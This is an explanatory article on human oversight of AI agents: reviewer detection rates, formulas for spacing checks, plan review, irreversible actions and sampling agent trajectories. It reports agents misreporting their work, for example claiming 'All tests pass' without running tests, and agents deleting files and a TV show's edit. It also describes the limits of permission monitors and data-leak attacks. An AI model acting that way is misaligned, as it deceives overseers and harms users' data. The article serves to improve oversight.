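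Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a typical user. The article doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

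Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

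Approving a prompt also differs from reading a trajectory. The prompt interrupts someone who usually wants to get on with the task, and it doesn't show what led up to the command. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for a deliberate look.

### Detection rates in more careful reviews

People do better when reviewing is their main task, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the available checks but contained a defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

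Experts reviewing other kinds of work catch errors at similar rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a research paper, and in another trial, short training packages helped only modestly.

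These figures suggest that d is between a quarter and a half for a careful reviewer. But researchers chose which errors to plant, and easier or harder errors would have changed the rate.

False alarms also take time. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the AI's correct assessments. If one in ten looks at error-free work led to a 20-minute investigation, a five-minute look would take about seven minutes on average.

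### Tired reviewers and rare errors

People tend to notice less the longer they monitor something. This is called vigilance decline, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) credits the psychologist Norman Mackworth with demonstrating it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged a series of news fragments, some of them fake. Their accuracy at detecting fakes fell from 71% in the first ten responses to 61% in responses 21 to 30. The comparison was exploratory, and some of the fall could be due to people dropping out partway.

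Checking an agent occasionally gives a person time to recover between looks, which watching it continuously does not. But breaks may not prevent habituation. Code review usually happens in separate sessions, yet *Beyond Lexical Metrics* still found signs of habituation in how often reviewers approved AI-written code, a rate that changed gradually. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with permission prompts, which it calls "approval fatigue".

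Even a fresh reviewer tends to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Researchers have found this low-prevalence effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. Before each block of images, the experimenters told the students what proportion was cancerous. When the proportion was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When it was higher, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

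When few cells are cancerous, judging an ambiguous one healthy is partly reasonable, because it probably is. This becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it often does with serious errors by agents.

In the eight-hour example, one step in 600 contains a serious error, which is far rarer than one cell in ten. But if a person looks every 55 minutes, about one look in six will come after a new error. If they look every 15 minutes, about one in 21 will. Looking more often could therefore lower d if people respond to how often their looks find something. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

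People catch a larger share of bad actions when there are more of them, although the studies behind this comparison differ in other ways. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of them. That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, where only one prompt in each session was dangerous. However, Yan's prompts used plain language, and the type of action made a large difference. Only 12% of participants refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

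A recent failure can briefly make people more alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

Practice with more frequent errors may also help a supervisor catch them. In a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it from 20% to 50% among the images that came with feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells. Between inspections, a supervisor could try something similar by reviewing old trajectories with known errors.

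### Errors that another look won't catch

The formula assumes that a second look is as likely to catch an error as the first. Suppose a person catches half of all errors at the first look. If every error has a 50% chance of being caught at each look, three looks will catch 87.5% of them. But if the person always recognizes half of the errors and never recognizes the other half, three looks will still catch only 50%.

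In the eight-hour example, the best interval is 32 minutes in the first case. It rises to 77 minutes in the second, because only half the errors are worth looking for, which halves the effective hazard rate. A person who knows only that they catch half of the errors can't tell which interval to use.

Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. The rate also varied with skill, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers, although each of these groups had only six or seven people.

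One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or testing a canceled charge might not reveal this. A person would have to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked more than the task required. In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual defect. In 35 cases they produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognize it. Participants who missed a defect rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Someone that confident has little reason to look again and might well repeat the same check if they did.

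Anthropic's results show a similar overlap between what people and software miss. Testers refused 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, but six (5%) of the 116 that it let through. If human and automated misses had been independent, these rates should have been about the same. Because testers also tended to miss the commands that auto mode missed, adding a human approval after auto mode would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

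Sometimes the person can't see the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files. A command to run a setup script looks routine even if the script is harmful, and reading the prompt more often doesn't reveal what the script contains.

A trajectory contains more information, but a reader can't catch every error from it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the agent's error before the failure. In the other 28%, even a perfect reader would have needed outside knowledge to spot the error. Readers can also disagree about what they see. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people judged whether agents had really verified their work. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 0 is chance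 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A supervisor can act as soon as one look finds a problem, so extra looks don't cause the additional misses that majority voting can cause. Epping and colleagues also found that when cancerous cells were rare, taking the majority view of several students led to more misses than relying on one student. This happens with majority voting whenever each person is more likely to be wrong than right, even if their judgments are independent.

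A different kind of look may catch something new when more looks of the same kind stop helping. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), people caught only 12% to 26% of the errors that specialist agents made across three experiments, but they caught different kinds of errors than the agents did, which relied mostly on code and logs. In one case, a person noticed that the measurements had shifted toward the wrong crystal structure, and the agents then found and corrected a bias in how they chose samples.

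Several automated reviewers together can also catch more errors than the best one alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions of information the papers should have contained. Similar reviewers add less. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that they were worth only about two independent votes.

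Feedback can also improve d. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their own results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects participants resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Long looks and short looks

A longer look costs more but may catch more. When a person uses the best interval for a given length of look, the time lost per hour is

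2√(λL·c(1/d − 1/2))

The best length for a look is therefore the one that minimizes c(1/d − 1/2), where c is the look's length and d is the share of errors it catches. Suppose a five-minute look catches 30% of errors and a ten-minute look catches 60%. The five-minute looks should be 23 minutes apart and lose 26 minutes an hour, while the ten-minute looks should be 51 minutes apart and lose 24. If the ten-minute look caught less than about 52% of errors, the five-minute looks would be better.

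There is little evidence on whether people keep catching more defects the longer they look. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that reading for longer would have helped people find the defects they missed.

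*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied how many lines an AI model could look up in the original company accounts while reviewing financial summaries. With one lookup, the model caught a third of the planted errors, because it chose the faulty line about twice as often as a random lookup would have. Further lookups had diminishing returns. If people also check the most suspicious thing first, the opening minutes of a look will be the most productive.

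Unlike the AI reviewer, a person might spend all of a two-minute look catching up with the agent. Short looks also show the work in fragments. If an agent stores prices in dollars in one file and cents in another, each change may look fine alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so that the person can judge related actions side by side.

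Looking more often may not help people recognize problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected those actions once visible. Interviews suggested that people intervened when they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgment.

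### Raw traces and summaries

How software presents a trajectory affects both c and d. Raw traces contain the most detail, but few people read them closely. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped an agent's reasoning or gave up reading it because it took too much time or contained too much information.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used a web-browsing agent and saw its full trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six people noticed.

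The second study tested three kinds of handmade summary. People correctly rejected 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a short text with linked evidence, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the differences in these rates are only suggestive. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right websites in a sensible order, but may not show that it misread one of them.

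The third study combined the best features in a new interface and compared it with the raw trace. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the raw trace, but overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new interface and 3.6 with the raw trace. The new interface seems to have made looks faster without increasing d much, and it may have made people less likely to check again.

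Other displays have improved accuracy more. In *AgentStepper* (2026), computer science students had 12 minutes to find a bug that had made an agent fail. Those with ordinary logs succeeded in two of 12 attempts, while those with a display that summarized each event in a sentence and showed every change to the code succeeded in six of ten. In one task, a tool had reported success without changing the code, which was obvious from the list of changes but hard to find in the logs. The two groups scored about the same on general questions about what an agent had done.

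*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display of coding sessions with 20 people. With the display, they answered 95% of questions about the sessions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with an ordinary interface. But people in both experiments were told what to look for, whereas a supervisor usually has to suspect a problem before asking such a question.

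In everyday use, the summary is normally the agent's own final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the recorded actions in more than 5,000 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and its message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to only about one action in 11. If serious errors were spread evenly across actions, the message would leave out the faulty action in about ten cases out of 11. Agents probably mention their more important actions, so the true rate may be lower.

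When an agent departed from its plan, its message tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. Agents also sometimes reported results they had never checked. One wrote "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, without running them. A person could not have detected this by rereading the message, but could have done so in a few seconds by searching the trajectory for the command that runs the tests.

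## Where in a task to place a check

A schedule set in hours doesn't account for what the agent is doing at each check. A person could instead check after the agent makes a plan, before it makes a payment, or once it completes a draft. Counting steps makes these points easier to compare.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out which steps a person should check to get a correct result in the least time.

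### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same routine. They checked whether the result looked right, and if it didn't, they read from the beginning to find the first wrong step. They then explained the mistake to the agent and waited for it to redo the work from that step. The agent's list of its actions could mislead them. In one run, the list gave July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9.

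In the model, each step has some chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils every later step until the person has the agent fix it. If the person checks the work and finds it correct, they never have to look at those steps again. Otherwise, they read forward from the last step they confirmed.

Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i and will check next after step j. Let M(i, j) be the expected time to finish from there, and let M\*(i) be the lowest value of M(i, j) for any choice of j. Confirming takes c, diagnosing takes g for each step and redoing takes r for each step. Then

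M(i, j) = c + P(i, j)·M\*(j) + Σ F(i, s)·[g(s − i) + r(j − s + 1) + M\*(s − 1)]

P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right. F(i, s) is the chance that step s is the first wrong one, and the sum covers every s from i + 1 to j.

The person always spends c on the check. If no step is wrong, they continue from step j. If step s is the first wrong one, they read s − i steps to find it and wait while the agent redoes everything from s to j. They then continue with only the steps before s confirmed. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the task and the time to explain a correction, because neither affects where the checks should go.

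### Solving the model from the last step

The value of a check depends on what happens after it, so the calculation starts at the end of the task, where no more time is needed. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a task has five steps with success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time.

After step 4, the only choice is to check after step 5. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong. In that case the person spends one unit on diagnosis and one on the redo, and is back at step 4. If x is the expected cost, then

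x = 1 + 0.15(2 + x)

which gives 1.53.

After step 3, the person can stop at step 4 or go straight to step 5. If they go straight to step 5, there is a 15% chance that step 4 was wrong, which takes one unit to diagnose and two to redo and puts them back at step 3. There is a 12.75% chance that only step 5 was wrong, which takes two units to diagnose and one to redo and puts them back at step 4. So

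x = 1 + 0.15(3 + x) + 0.1275(3 + 1.53)

which gives 2.39. Stopping at step 4 every time would cost 3.06, so the person should skip that check.

Repeating the calculation back to the start gives the whole schedule.

| Last confirmed step | Best next check | Expected cost from there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
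| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The person should check after the two risky steps at the start and again at the end. This costs 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. (The text of the paper recommends step 3 as the next check after step 2, but by its own equation that choice costs 3.72 instead of 3.22.)

### Spacing for equal steps

If every step has the same small chance of error, ε, there is a shortcut. Suppose the person checks every n steps. The chance of an error in each stretch is about nε, and on average the error falls in the middle. The person then diagnoses about n/2 steps and the agent redoes about n/2. The cost per step is therefore

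c/n + εn(g + r)/2

and it is lowest when

n ≈ √(2c/(ε(g + r)))

A simulated image-editing task in the same paper had an error rate of 9% per step. Confirming took 10 seconds, diagnosing a step took 3 and redoing one took 10. With these values, the formula gives a check about every four steps. If the error rate fell a hundredfold, to 0.09%, the gap between checks would widen only tenfold, to about 41 steps.

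In the eight-hour example, where each lost step takes half a minute to recover, the best spacing is about 110 steps. This matches the 55 minutes that the square-root rule gives in clock time, but counting steps is more useful when the agent's pace is uneven.

The full model can also handle steps that differ in reliability. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which steps 6 to 9 were much less reliable than the rest, the model clustered the checks around those four. But exact placement may matter less than the number of checks. In other simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than a schedule that placed the best number of checks at random.

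### The experiment

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and cooked in the video game *Overcooked*. Each task took 8 to 16 steps. Each person supervised each task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. The two versions of a task had different content but an error in the same place.

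Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for *Overcooked* and 7% for image editing. Afterward, 39 of the 48 people (81%) said they preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that checkpoints disrupted their flow.

The benefit came almost entirely from catching early errors. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error was early and by 2% when it was in the middle. When the error was late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing and little work was left to redo.

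Each of the compared runs contained one error, which is close to the average at the accuracy the experimenters assumed, but the number would vary in real runs. Extra checks only take time in a run with no errors. In a run with three errors, they could save much more time than they did here. People also had nothing else to do during the 15-minute session, so checkpoints didn't interrupt other work.

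### Testing the premises

The simulated agent was right on 87.5% of steps in shopping, 91% in image editing and 93% in *Overcooked*. At those rates, only about a third of runs would finish without an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that after a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. With the image-editing times, checks would be about seven steps apart in software engineering, five in computer use, and 30 for an agent that makes one error in 600 steps.

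These rates may still overstate the need for checks, because the model assumes that agents never repair their own mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 annotated runs by coding agents and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Only the errors an agent fails to repair should count toward ε.

The assumption that errors spread has better support. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that the step right after a wrong one was also wrong 40.4% of the time in software engineering and 58.1% in computer use. Both figures are far above the usual error rate, but too low to match the model's assumption that one error spoils every step after it.

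The best spacing between checks depends heavily on how long a person takes to return to the task. If returning to the image-editing task took five minutes instead of ten seconds, the best spacing would be about 23 steps. The task in the experiment had only 12 steps, so a single check at the end would be enough. The saving in the experiment therefore doesn't carry over directly to someone who is busy with other work.

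The model also counts every second the agent spends redoing work as a second of the person's time. In the experiment, the agent's work took 78% of the total time, confirmation took 13%, and diagnosis took 9%. Someone who does other work during a redo loses much less time. If diagnosis took three seconds a step in the eight-hour example and the redo took none of the person's time, the best spacing between checks would rise from 110 steps to about 350, or nearly three hours. A person with a deadline would still have reason to check earlier.

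Diagnosis may also be harder than it is in the model. In the observations before the experiment, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of those, it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake, since it had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

Even when a reader finds a mistake, it may not be the one that made the run fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted an agent many times from points along 47 failed coding runs to measure its chance of success at each point. They then asked AI judges to name the first wrong step in each run. At 64 of the 95 named steps they tested, the agent's chance of success hadn't dropped. A human annotator did only a little better, with no drop at 5 of 10 steps.

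Acting on a wrong diagnosis can waste work. Shen and colleagues calculated that using their measurements to decide when to abandon a run and start again would raise the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Starting again at the step a judge had named made success slightly less likely. A person who isn't sure which step caused the problem may do better to test an explanation before ordering a long redo.

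Redoing the work can also repeat the mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI annotator judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, it traced the error to the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have carried the problem into the next attempt. Fixing those runs requires correcting the source as well as the faulty step.

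Better software can make a redo easier and more reliable. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved the agent's context together with the state of its environment, so that the agent could return to an earlier point with information from its previous attempts. This improved success rates on long engineering tasks. In the spacing formula, a lower r means fewer checks.

### Checking the plan first

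In several studies, errors started early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run. Zhao and colleagues put the decisive error in failed runs at a median of step 7, with the first visible sign around step 16. Those runs had a median of 27 steps.

This is partly because the first error in a failed run will usually come before the middle even if the agent's chance of error is the same at every step. With 27 steps and the 34% success rate in that study, a constant rate would put the median first error at about step 10. The observed figure is earlier, but not by enough to prove that the opening steps are much riskier than the rest.

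A better argument for checking early is that some mistakes become harder to correct as a run continues. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the run. The table gives the share of tasks in a benchmark of short tasks that the agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

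| When the agent received the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learned its true goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that had known it from the start. When the agent learned it 30% of the way through, most of the benefit was gone. The samples were small, and the pattern didn't always hold. On a set of harder coding tasks, learning a missing rule or limit 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

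A person can't rely on an agent to ask about missing instructions in time. In 300 sessions with incomplete instructions, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may ask sooner, but a person who reviews the plan doesn't have to depend on the agent to ask.

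Mistakes in a plan are also hard to trace afterward. *TrajAudit* (2026), a tool that diagnoses failed coding runs, found the decisive error 54% to 57% of the time when the error was near the middle of the run, but only 19% to 26% of the time when it was in the first fifth. The tool often pointed instead to a later step, where a flawed plan first showed up in the code.

In the eight-hour example, suppose a person would otherwise discover a bad plan at the first look, after 55 minutes. A five-minute plan review then saves time if it has more than about a one-in-eleven chance of catching such a mistake. Users seem to find plans easier to judge than single actions. But the experiment supplied the missing information automatically, whereas a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A plan is more useful to a reviewer if it lists the agent's assumptions and what the agent will deliver.

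An agent with a sound plan can still make mistakes in carrying it out. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent planned to enter a project's folder and build a website there. At step 2, the command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent built the whole site in the wrong place and found out only at step 23. A person who looked briefly at the work after the first few actions might have caught the error, which wasn't visible in the plan.

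*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) gives another reason to check early, which is that longer drafts are harder to review. Its model calculates how to space a fixed number of reviews. Suppose a task has 11 stages and three reviews, each of which removes half of the remaining error. With a moderate penalty for long drafts, the reviews should come after stages 2, 5 and 9. The gaps between reviews grow as the draft gets longer, but only two stages follow the last review because the work done in them is not reviewed.

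### Actions that nobody can undo

The spacing formula shows why more frequent looks don't prevent harm like the database deletion at step 437. Suppose irreversible mistakes cause an average harm of h per step. The cost per step becomes

c/n + εn(g + r)/2 + h

Checking more often doesn't change h, so the best spacing between checks is the same however large h is.

TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A person checking once an hour would have about a 3% chance of looking during those 103 seconds, and even then many of the files would already be gone.

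An earlier check might reveal the mistaken belief behind a deletion, but only if it happens to come at the right time. A check immediately before the deletion doesn't depend on how often the person inspects the agent, though they still have to judge the action correctly.

Whether such a check is worth the time depends on the harm, the chance of a mistake and how well the person reviews the action. Suppose each of the roughly eight irreversible actions in the eight-hour run has a one-in-600 chance of being a serious mistake that would take 40 hours to fix. The expected repair time is then four minutes per action. A one-minute approval that catches half of the mistakes would save two minutes of repair on average. If the person refused only 13.6% of bad actions, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the approval would save about half a minute and wouldn't be worth the time.

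The value of a check rises quickly with the size of the harm. If a mistake would lose a company 4,000 hours, the same inattentive approval would save 54 minutes for each minute spent. Time is also a poor measure of some harms, such as exposing a patient's records. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy.

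*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends putting checks before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. A scheduled inspection can often serve as one of these checks. If an inspection is due 20 steps before the agent will publish its work, the person can delay it until just before publication and check everything at once. An agent can also draft 30 emails and wait for one review before sending any of them.

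A message asking for a person's decision should make that decision easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises including the outcome at stake, the options and a recommendation. The message should end with a question the person can answer in one line. The person also needs the power to reject the work or narrow its scope, since otherwise they are accountable for something they can't control.

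### Recognizing irreversible actions

Software can sort some actions in advance. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent interface with approval controls, labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the person has to approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent goes ahead. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval.

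*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it from the server.

A backup meets only the first condition, and restoring it can do new damage. In tests, an agent changed a file and another writer then edited it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other writer's edit. A procedure that merged the versions kept both changes if they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. For actions like these, the interval between checks does matter, because the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work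 other people may have built on it.

How often a person has to approve something depends heavily on how "irreversible" is defined. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. They rated 62% as harmless to call, such as tools that only read data, and put 29% in the two classes whose effects are hardest to undo. Agents call the harmless tools far more often, which helps explain why Anthropic found that only 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible.

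But a cautious rule would require approval for every action that someone couldn't exactly undo. When Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, about 22% of calls needed approval. At that rate, the eight-hour run would produce more than 200 prompts instead of eight. The resulting approval fatigue could leave the worst actions less well protected.

People may also disagree about where an action belongs. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more cautious. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, which depend on where the agent is working.

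An action's class can also depend on earlier steps. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has read private data can leak it through the address it requests. A rule that took account of what the agent had already read would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could trace, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. The first rule added only nine prompts across the 1,209 harmless runs.

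If a system makes an action reversible, a person may be able to check it afterward instead of approving it beforehand. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a file or database before the agent overwrites or deletes it. This method works only for things the system controls, so *Parallax* still recommends human approval for irreversible actions that reach the outside world.

Limiting the agent's access also helps when nobody has recognized the danger. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. If it had worked on a copy, the editors could have checked the result before anything replaced the original.

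## How much of the trajectory to read

At a checkpoint or after a run, a person has to decide how many of the agent's steps to read. Reading all 960 steps of the eight-hour run at ten seconds each would take two hours and 40 minutes. Auditors often handle the same problem by checking a random sample.

### How many steps to sample

Suppose a share p of an agent's steps are bad and a person reads n steps chosen at random. Each step has a chance of 1 − p of being fine, so the chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad step, this has to be 5% or less, which means

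n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Share of steps that are bad | Steps to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The length of the trajectory doesn't appear in the formula. If 1% of steps are bad, a person needs to read about 299 steps whether the agent took 10,000 or a million. A short run needs slightly fewer, because each step the person reads leaves fewer unread. In a 960-step run with ten bad steps, reading 248 steps is enough.

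The same formula works for whole runs. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses it to show with 99% confidence that an outcome occurs in fewer than 5% of an agent's attempts. That takes 90 attempts without the outcome, and the audit plan called for 96.

### The rule of three

A person can also work backward from a clean sample, meaning one with no errors. The highest error rate that is still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the p for which (1 − p)^n equals 5%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

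highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or complications. They credited the rule to the statistician Hanley and advised using it for samples of more than 30. By this rule, 300 steps without an error put an agent's error rate below about 1%.

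That limit is a deliberately cautious bound, not an estimate of the rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a bound in a later decision can backfire. In the eight-hour example, an error rate of 1% per step would mean 1.2 serious errors an hour, and a person following the square-root rule would look every 22 minutes. At the true rate of 0.2 an hour, they would look only every 55 minutes.

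The article recommends starting from what is already known, such as the agent's record on similar work, and updating it with the sample. Someone with no such record can't simply assume ignorance, because the answer depends on how ignorance is expressed. After 300 steps without an error, two standard ways of expressing it give average error rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking, before applying the rule of three, how thorough the search for problems was. If a reader recognizes only half of the bad steps they read, finding none in 300 steps puts the rate of bad steps below 2%, not 1%.

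### What an auditor may conclude

Audit regulators have rules for drawing conclusions from samples. PCAOB's *AS 2315* applies to auditors of American public companies, and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) is the Irish edition of ISA 530. Under both, auditors set a tolerable rate, the highest rate of departures from a company's procedures that they can accept. PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more if other evidence supports the same conclusion.

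In PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor examines 60 items. The sample supports the conclusion that the true rate is tolerable if the auditor finds no departures, but not if there are two or more. The example doesn't cover exactly one departure. If the true rate were 5%, samples of 60 would contain one departure or none about 19% of the time, so accepting a sample with one departure would carry a risk well above the 5% to 10% that PCAOB mentions elsewhere. To allow for one departure at 95% confidence, the auditor would need 93 items. For an agent with a tolerable rate of 1%, allowing for one bad step raises the sample from 299 steps to 473.

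In discovery sampling, auditors check just enough items to reveal at least one error if errors are as common as they fear. Neither standard uses the term, but the 299-step sample works this way. If the person finds even one error, they stop relying on the agent's work and investigate.

IAASA requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation they find. They can treat a deviation as a fluke only in "extremely rare circumstances" and after collecting more evidence. If several deviations share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may check every item with that feature. Similarly, if a person samples a step in which an agent reported passing tests it had not run, they should search the whole trajectory for similar reports.

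A clean sample suggests that the error rate is low, but doesn't show that the run is free of errors. If the person checks 300 of the 960 steps at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the run contains fewer than eight bad steps. Seven bad steps may be tolerable if they are all clumsy variable names, but not if any of them could be a deleted database.

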